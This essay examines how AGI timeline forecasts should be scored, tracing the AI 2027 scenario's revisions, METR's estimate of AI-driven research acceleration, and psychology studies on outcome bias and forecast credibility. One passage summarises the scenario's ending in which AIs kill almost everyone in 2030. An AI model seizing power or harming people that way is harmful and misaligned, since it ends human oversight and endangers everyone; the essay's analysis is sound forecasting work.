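The first five rows come from the 2025 survey, whose participants were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about right, but they underestimated revenue by half. Todd, who wrote the 2025 article behind 80,000 Hours' case for AGI by 2030, says that he was more bullish than most of the panel and still underestimated the pace of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it. Todd reckons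 it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

AI has progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

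Other scorecards look much worse for forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger has recorded one hit and four misses, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site collects what it calls the loudest predictions, which tend to give early dates. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the State of AI Report's last ten predictions were two hits, three misses and five partials. Todd's scorecard is also biased, because he chose which forecasts to revisit and was defending an article that people had accused of hype. The results are compatible because people who make bold public announcements have been too early, while panels that answered a long list of questions have been too late.

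### "Benchmarks aren't AGI"

Sceptics can accept every row of that table and still argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, because a system might master tidy tasks with clear answers while lacking something that ordinary work requires. Epoch AI concedes much of this. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in its survey, is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its problems come one at a time with quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines.

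Epoch AI's results also contain the best evidence for the sceptics. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI, as Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have done. When both sides gave a score the same probability, the Bayes factor between them is 1, so the score is not evidence for either side.

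The reply is less convincing for results that sceptics expected not to see. In spring 2025, some of them pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy but on which leading models scored under 5%. Metaculus forecasters now expect a top score of about 96% before 2027. The benchmark's defenders always warned that solving it would not amount to AGI, so sceptics need not concede the whole argument. But those who took the low scores as a sign of slow progress should take high ones as a sign of fast progress. Revenue, which Epoch AI estimates grew nearly fivefold in 2025, is even harder to dismiss as a test-taking trick, because customers presumably pay for something they can use.

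Todd sees no large effects of AI on employment or GDP so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. If AI were already close to replacing people in most office work, one might have expected larger effects by now, though companies take time to adopt any technology.

### How much a run of misses can count

Every AGI forecast whose date has come has missed, unless one accepts the claims that AGI is already here. These misses don't give a base rate for the next forecast, because all the forecasters were waiting for the same event. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to the 15 failures that Armstrong and Sotala counted, as if they were separate trials, would give the next forecast a 1 in 17 chance of coming true. But the record would contain only misses on the day before AGI arrived, whether that day was in 2028 or 2128.

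Even the 60 years without AGI since 1965 are weaker evidence against such forecasts than they seem. Suppose someone in 1965 had sincerely made the forecast in Platt's law, with a constant hazard and a median always 30 years away. They would have expected a 25% chance of seeing no AGI for 60 years. Those years can therefore multiply the odds against their forecast by at most four, however many people repeated it in the meantime.

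The base rate is more useful for judging a particular kind of forecaster. A reader has grounds to add some years to a date volunteered by someone who works on AGI, and to expect that what a company leader promises within six months may take as much as 18. Neither adjustment has been tested on AGI itself. The first relies on surveys whose respondents mostly expected nearer milestones to take longer than they did, and the second is Todd's, based on a year and a half of such milestones.

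Forecasts of a short wait are much easier to test than forecasts of a long one. If Metaculus forecasters still gave a median wait of 11 months for weakly general AI when asked in October 2027, and again in each of the following two years, they would be repeating Platt's law on a smaller scale. With a constant hazard and an 11-month median, the chance of three years passing without the event is only about 10%, so those three years would be stronger evidence against their forecasts than the 60 years since 1965 are against a forecaster who always said 30 years.

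## How was AI 2027 judged before its year arrived?

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that AGI will arrive soon, and people judged it several times before 2027 began. In August 2025, White House officials declared that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproven. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo, the lead author, had pushed back his date for AGI. In November 2026, he and his colleagues announced that they expected AGI in 2027 after all.

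*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast with its AIs as it would without them. The AIs come close to automating all coding in early 2027, then improve themselves over the rest of the year until they far surpass the best people at every mental task. In one of two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing its Chinese rival and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humanity survives.

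When *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began drafting, over a year before publication.

The launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario was published, the authors added a note to its introduction explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

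### August 2025: "effectively proven wrong"

The first verdicts followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had written that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The longer text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) shows that he was attacking the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which one leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind, rather than commenting on a missed date. He pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising.

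Those observations hardly count against *AI 2027*, which puts the take-off in 2027 and has OpenBrain's American competitors only three to nine months behind it in 2025. Sacks's view and the scenario both predict a close race in August 2025, so the Bayes factor between them is near 1. Sacks acknowledged that the race was dynamic and the picture could change.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, compared this to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing and announcing in 1911 that the danger had been imaginary. Mowshowitz conceded that Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within about a year. Krishnan gave no date, so it is unclear which forecast he thought had failed.

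Mowshowitz also pointed out that the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had just called AGI by 2027 a remote prospect in *The New York Times*, expected AGI in 8 to 15 years. That would probably have surprised many readers of Marcus' article.

The sceptics had some evidence on their side. That August, Kokotajlo moved his own median to the end of 2029, about a year and a half later than in April. The change was sizeable, but it fell far short of disproving the forecast.

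### Two medians over eight years

AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median dates for AGI, by which it means TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
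| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two medians are the group's guesses, based on the 30% and then 40% chance he gave of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, and Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI. Still, no plausible correction would change the overall pattern. Kokotajlo's median moved about 40 years earlier between 2018 and 2024, and Lifland's moved almost 30 years earlier between 2021 and early 2025. Kokotajlo's then moved two and a half years later, and Lifland's three and a half.

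Elapsed time explains almost none of that later movement. If Kokotajlo had given AGI a 3% chance in April 2025 of arriving by January 2026, and about 12% to each year around his median, nine months without AGI would have moved the median by about six weeks. The rest came from other evidence and from corrections to the group's model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his date by two years, partly because critics had found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027* and partly because there was evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He told AXRP that the blogger titotal had made some good points, though he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

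### January 2026: "rolled back his timeline"

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new computer model of AI progress, and many news stories followed. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, the group now expected autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

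The business magazine Inc got the most wrong. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills people in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Several outlets had implied that the group was confident about 2027. They had compared the group's old mode with the new model's output, and the Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labeled as showing results for Lifland's settings. Those dates came from a single run with every setting at its median value, whose result can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with varied settings.

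The first row of this table shows the comparison the press made. The others compare like with like.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous coding, in the press | 2027 (modal year) | Early 2030s (Lifland's settings) | At least 3 years later |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
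| Modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 years later |

The group was right about the method, but the journalists were right that its dates had moved later. Lifland's median moved about as far as the headlines implied. The journalists' bigger error was treating the change as an admission that 2027 had been wrong. Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved by only a year or two, and Lifland estimated on AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modes.

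### Grading the scenario's first year

AI 2027 included dated numbers so that people could check the scenario before 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means that six months' worth of predicted progress took a year.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
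|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures.

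AI 2027's April 2025 graph of AI's time horizon contained an error, and its curve was higher than the model's central path. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress in time horizons was 66% as fast as the published curve and 104% as fast as the central path. The published curve is the fairer test of the forecast because readers saw it, though the central path is the better test of the model.

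In AI 2027, the events between publication and the beginning of 2027 take about 21 months. At 65% of that pace they would take 32 months, so the take-off from automated coding to superintelligence would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

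The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. It argued that the important measure was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people developing it, and that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario called for. The group's side replied that AI companies' revenue, which also measures usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction.

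The objection was a good one, because AI research speeds up in the scenario as AIs do more of it, so a world with strong benchmarks and little uplift would never reach the take-off. But the low score was partly an artefact, because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025, which made the scenario's starting point too high.

### April and August 2026: the dates move earlier

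The group's next two revisions moved its forecasts earlier. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for an Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that Kokotajlo's had changed by a similar amount. AI time horizons had been doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced what he thought an Automated Coder would need to do, from completing 80% of tasks that take a person three years to 80% of tasks that take one year, after trying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

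In August the group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

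His overall median was earlier, at November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but his interval ran to October 2070. Their medians differed by about two years and their 90th percentiles by about 40.

The group also regraded the scenario and found that progress was at 70–90% of its pace, with a rough central figure of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had meanwhile added a note with the same 75% to their February grading. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group's biggest miss was on how much the public would care about AI, which did not change at all in one survey. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened.

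### Three milestones

These revisions use three milestones. The first is the Automated Coder (AC). The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is reached once a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The last is TED-AI, the group's working definition of AGI.

| Date of forecast | AC median (Kokotajlo / Lifland) | SAR | TED-AI median (Kokotajlo / Lifland) |
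|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 / early 2032 | | December 2030 / January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | | About 1.5 years earlier for both |
| August 2026 | November 2027 / January 2030 | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027 (all authors) | No single date: 35–65% before 2028 |

The 2027 in the last row is for SAR and the December 2030 in the first row is for TED-AI, so the gap of three years or more between them is not a change in the group's forecast. Reading it as one would be the same kind of mistake as January's, in the other direction.

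Subtracting one median date from another is also a misleading way to estimate the time between two events. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The time until AC and the time from AC to TED-AI both have long right tails, so the median of their total is larger than the sum of their medians.

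### November 2026: METR's estimate

On 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR, the research group that measures time horizons, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their evidence was about 15 interviews, staff surveys, and internal figures on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models.

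METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

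The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to keep information from competitors.

Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument goes in three steps:

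- Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the figures, she uses a range of two to three.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the work has to rise by the square of the increase, or 4 to 9 times.
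- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the amount of help needed keeps growing. She arrives at roughly 10 times.

Anthropic's staff estimated informally that AI was making them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because her figure is very uncertain and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. But even half the staff's estimate would far exceed the doubling that Kokotajlo had assumed for programmers in August.

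Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. This increase of 0.7 is about 80% of the 0.9 increase METR had estimated. It put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, which had been the furthest behind in February.

They now expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. Both forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development substantially. They were urging companies to do so, however, because they thought nobody knew how to make a SAR safe.

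### Why a 4% surprise is worse than a passed median

Less than three months earlier, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

An outcome given a 4% chance adds a penalty of 4.6 bits under the log score, compared with 1 bit for a passed median, and can multiply the odds against the model by up to 25 instead of 2. A date passing without AGI would count that heavily against a forecast only if the forecast had given a 96% chance of AGI by then. The short interval makes the surprise worse. A forecaster who misses a median several years ahead may have been unlucky about some event along the way, but there was little time for that between August and November. The model was more likely wrong about how fast AI speeds up research, or about how much it was already doing so in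 August.

AI's effect on the pace of research is the central quantity in the group's model, and the scenario had included dated predictions of it since April 2025. It would therefore be a weak defence for the group to object that no critic had named this event in advance, as Cournot's principle requires.

A better defence is that METR may have measured it wrongly. Suppose that a rival model gave a 40% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7. If METR's estimate were certain, the Bayes factor against the group's model would be 0.4 / 0.04 = 10. Now suppose instead that METR was only ten times as likely to report what it did if the acceleration had really reached 1.7 as if it had not. The factor becomes

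(0.4 × 10 + 0.6) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 3.4

If METR was five times as likely, the factor is 2.2. So doubt about the measurement makes the surprise much weaker evidence, but still slightly stronger than any passed median could be.

The error was also the opposite of the one critics of *AI 2027* had been looking for. In January, newspapers had presented its forecast as too early, but by November the group's model had turned out too slow. The group listed several possible causes but reached no firm conclusion.

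### How good is the new forecast?

Since the model had failed, Lifland and colleagues relied on several simpler methods as well.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
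| The group's model, keeping only the runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late. They are also not independent, because most of the data describes one company and some of it comes from that company's own employees. The last method discards more than 96% of the model's runs and relies on the rest, but a model that assigned such a low probability to the present may be no better at forecasting next year.

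Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group had gone slightly too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were only now making a change they should have made months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the speed of their own progress, and he asked what else anyone had expected METR to find.

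That criticism is partly fair. People who had dismissed the companies' statements as marketing had reason to wait for an outside estimate, but in April the group had already treated the company researchers' confidence as some evidence.

Press coverage also reversed. Ten months after the stories about a delayed apocalypse, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

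The group's most confident author gave TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the least confident gave it 35%. If the year ends without TED-AI and nobody has slowed development, the miss will count against the first by a Bayes factor of at most 2.9 and against the second by at most 1.5. If companies or governments do slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### Was the title a mistake?

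Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thought the harm began with AI 2027's title. In an online discussion about who deserved credit for past AI forecasts, he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He also accused its writers of gaining attention at the expense of people who cooperated better. He had not complained at the time, because he didn't expect complaining to change anything.

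Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected, since they had interviewed him for advice early in the project. Yudkowsky noted that his own silence may have been an error. Kokotajlo at first remembered arguing for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but then checked a team survey and found it had been his third choice, behind *What 2027 Looks Like* and *Crunchtime 2027*. In hindsight he thought *What Superintelligence Looks Like* was the only one of the three that would have been better than the final title, but a colleague pointed out that its proposed web address also contained the year.

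Others defended the name. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and can correct them if it doesn't happen. One commenter thought no other title would have attracted as much attention. Another thought the year would hardly matter. People would forgive the title if AI had advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody considered it a normal technology, and otherwise calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped.

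That last argument underrates the problems the title had already caused by January 2026. It gave the modal year without indicating that the medians were later, and journalists then measured the change in the forecast from that year. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on dates more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thought the name had done good overall, because it had helped many readers see that AGI could arrive soon.

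## Why do people score a passed median as a miss?

A passed median can at most double the odds against a forecaster, but many people react much more strongly. Some newspapers covering *AI 2027* treated a later forecast date as a failure a year before the original date had arrived. Psychologists have hardly studied how people judge AGI forecasts, but for decades they have told people how things turned out and then asked them to judge doctors, geologists and financial advisers. Their experiments suggest several reasons why a passed median looks worse than it is.

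### Anything from 50% up sounds like a yes

People often hear a probability above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, and they call the forecast wrong if it doesn't. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe such a forecast as being on the "wrong side of maybe". Before the US Supreme Court ruled on Obamacare in 2012, an online prediction market gave a 75% chance that the court would strike the law down. The court upheld it, and David Leonhardt of *The New York Times* called the forecast "wrong". But the market had given that result a 25% chance, as Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* points out.

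The 2016 US presidential election is the best-known example. According to Knowledge at Wharton, many forecasters predicted a solid win for Hillary Clinton during the campaign. But their final forecasts differed widely. The last column below gives each forecast's log-score penalty after Donald Trump won.

| Forecaster | Clinton wins | Trump wins | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% | 1.8 bits |
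| *The New York Times* | 85% | 15% | 2.7 bits |
| HuffPost | 98% | 2% | 5.6 bits |

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about 15 times the chance of winning that HuffPost did. Anyone who checks only whether each forecast was above or below 50% will mark all three forecasters wrong and learn nothing about which of them to trust next time.

Vague words are safer for a forecaster's reputation. On Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock said that someone who had called a Clinton win a "distinct possibility" would have been safe from blame, because people take that phrase to mean anything from about 20% to 80%. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found the same spread in 1951, when he asked his colleagues what chance of an invasion they meant by a phrase in their joint report.

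Forecasters can also avoid blame by giving a low probability. *this one quick trick will allow you to become a star forecaster* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes fun of pundits who always say 40%. If the event happens, they can claim they saw it coming, and if it doesn't, they can say they never predicted it. The example forecast gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by about year 5 and a 50% chance by year 6. A forecaster who publishes only the 40% date from that curve will probably escape blame when it passes without AGI.

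### People judge a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it, and his doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

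Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. The students rated success higher in 44% of the pairs and failure higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Those the researchers asked thought outcomes shouldn't count.

Twenty students is a tiny sample, but a larger study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was between 0.77 and 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not affect the rating.

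Baron and Hershey think it is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. If you don't know what a doctor knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the doctor made a bad decision. Most people who hear about an AGI forecast can't check the reasoning behind it, so they are right to trust the forecaster a little less when the median passes. Judging by the result becomes a bias if they have the forecaster's full probability curve and still mark the forecast down as though the forecaster had promised AGI by that date.

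Hindsight bias can make this worse. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely others thought it beforehand. If the same thing happens with AGI, then after a median year of 2028 passes without it, many people will remember that outcome as having been obvious all along, and a forecast that gave AGI a 50% chance by then will look reckless to them. Baron and Hershey ruled out this effect by stating the probabilities in each case, but outside an experiment it could add to outcome bias.

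### Forecasts as advice

Outcomes affect the credibility of forecasters as well as decision-makers. In one experiment, 258 Americans and Canadians imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. Depending on the version they saw, the adviser called a substantial price rise "likely" or "unlikely", or put its chance at about 70% or 20%. In the scenario, they followed the advice and then learned what the price had done. The researchers combined ratings of the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and responsibility for the result into a credibility score. It averaged 6.97 when the more likely outcome had happened and 3.92 when it hadn't. In a second experiment, with 601 people and chances of 25% and 75%, the averages were 5.50 and 2.61.

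No adviser in either experiment had promised an outcome. When a perfectly calibrated adviser gives a 70% chance that the price will rise, it fails to rise three times in ten, and the adviser would lose credibility in this way each time.

The 601 participants also rated how clearly the adviser had recommended buying or not buying, although the adviser had never made a recommendation. The adviser's credibility depended strongly on whether the recommendation participants inferred turned out well. After the researchers accounted for that, credibility had no detectable connection with the distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

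People may treat AGI dates in the same way. A reader who hears "50% by 2028" may take it as advice to be ready by 2028, and some people have changed careers or put off long projects because of such dates. If 2028 passes without AGI, they will think the advice was bad, whatever the probability was. A 50% chance favors neither outcome, but naming a date and a number draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. Psychologists have found that even fairly low percentages can do this, while a word like "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't.

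### Numbers protect a forecaster only a little

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether forecasters keep more credibility when they state a number. They told 291 people that a volcanologist had called it "unlikely" that lava would reach a point 3.5 kilometres away, had given a "20% likelihood" of it, or had said both. The lava then went beyond that point. The volcanologist lost credibility with every version of the forecast, but lost the least with the number alone and the most with the word alone.

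Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of floods and forest fires. The forecaster lost about as much credibility with a range, such as 10–30%, as with a single figure of 20%. The researchers suspect that "unlikely" does badly because people take it to mean the event won't happen, while a number doesn't suggest that.

This finding applies to unlikely events that happened, but a passed median is an event that people expected and didn't get. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same team, included forecasts of that kind, and numbers helped only when the forecast probability was low. In the stock experiments, too, advisers who had said "likely" lost about as much credibility as advisers who had said 70% when the price didn't rise. So replacing "we expect AGI by 2028" with "50% by 2028" makes a forecast much easier to score properly,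 but it may not make people more forgiving.

### A date draws a line

A forecast with a boundary in it invites people to ask only which side the outcome fell on. In the five experiments reported by Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, people rated geologists and hydrologists after a flood or an eruption. The second experiment comes closest to a passed median. It had 248 participants, who read two forecasts of how far floodwater would spread from a river:

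- Geologist A gave a 50% probability to 4–7 km.
- Geologist B gave a 90% probability to 2–9 km.

The same probability curve could produce both of these forecasts. A had said in advance that the water was as likely to end up outside A's range as inside it, just as a median date leaves AGI as likely to come later as sooner. The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside A's range and inside B's. People still rated A much lower, at an average of 3.17 against 6.06 for B, on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

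Having a most likely value closer to the outcome didn't help a forecast much either. In the third experiment, 170 Norwegian students each read one forecast for each disaster. When the water reached 8 km, students who had read a forecast of 2–8 km, with 5 km most likely, judged it more correct than other students judged a forecast of 5–7 km, with 6 km most likely. The difference was larger among students who were good with numbers.

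This suggests that a forecaster would do better to publish a range. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, "AGI by 2030" can look wrong but "AGI between 2027 and 2050" can't, even if both describe the same probability distribution. But before the outcome is known, a range can make the forecaster seem less certain. In the fourth experiment, 180 students compared a hydrologist who said a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm with a colleague who said 20–60 cm. About 59% thought the hydrologist who gave a single number was more certain, and only 20% thought the colleague was. After the lake had risen, they rated the range about equally accurate at 40, 50 and 60 cm, but rated the single number less accurate the further the rise was from 40 cm.

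People can also be unimpressed by a correct range if it is too wide. Teigen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people chose between two estimates of the distance from Chicago to New York, which is 713 miles. Nine out of ten preferred 730–780 miles to 700–1,500 miles, though only the wider range contains the true distance. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, from 2027 to some time after 2050, could strike people as too wide in the same way.

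People are more forgiving of a forecast that says what "can" happen. In the last experiment, 195 students filled in how far the lake "can" rise, given an official range of 20–60 cm, and most wrote 60. They still judged that forecast fairly accurate when the lake rose by 70 cm. Companies that write that powerful AI "could" arrive by a certain date probably benefit from this, because readers are less likely to feel that anyone was wrong if the date passes.

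### Near misses feel like misses

People may also care more about whether a forecast was exactly right than about how far off it was. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies in which people made or judged single-number predictions. In its example, a machine produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 5 most often. Guessing the median, 4, gives the smallest average error, but guessing 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right. In the studies, people tended to choose the most likely outcome. According to INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, people's satisfaction fell sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, and far less as the error grew.

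A reader who thinks like this could easily take "AGI in 2028" to mean that 2028 is the most likely year, because that is the number they would have given. If AGI comes in 2030 instead, they may be almost as disappointed as if it had come in 2040. Forecasters can't solve this by giving people the modal year they seem to want, because it usually comes before the median and so is even more likely to pass without AGI.

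Teigen's students were not quite so strict, since they took some marks off for every extra 10 cm of error. People don't seem to judge single-number forecasts as simply right or wrong, but they take off the most marks for the first step away from the right number.

### Do people just dislike uncertainty?

There is only weak evidence that people want certainty and punish anyone who won't provide it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. They did not think worse of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. They did think worse of advisers who said they were "not sure".

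Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people act on uncertain advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who were paid for accurate forecasts. In one study, a statistical model predicted that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. Some participants also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the studies, people who saw such an interval were at least slightly more likely to use the model's or adviser's forecast instead of their own, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

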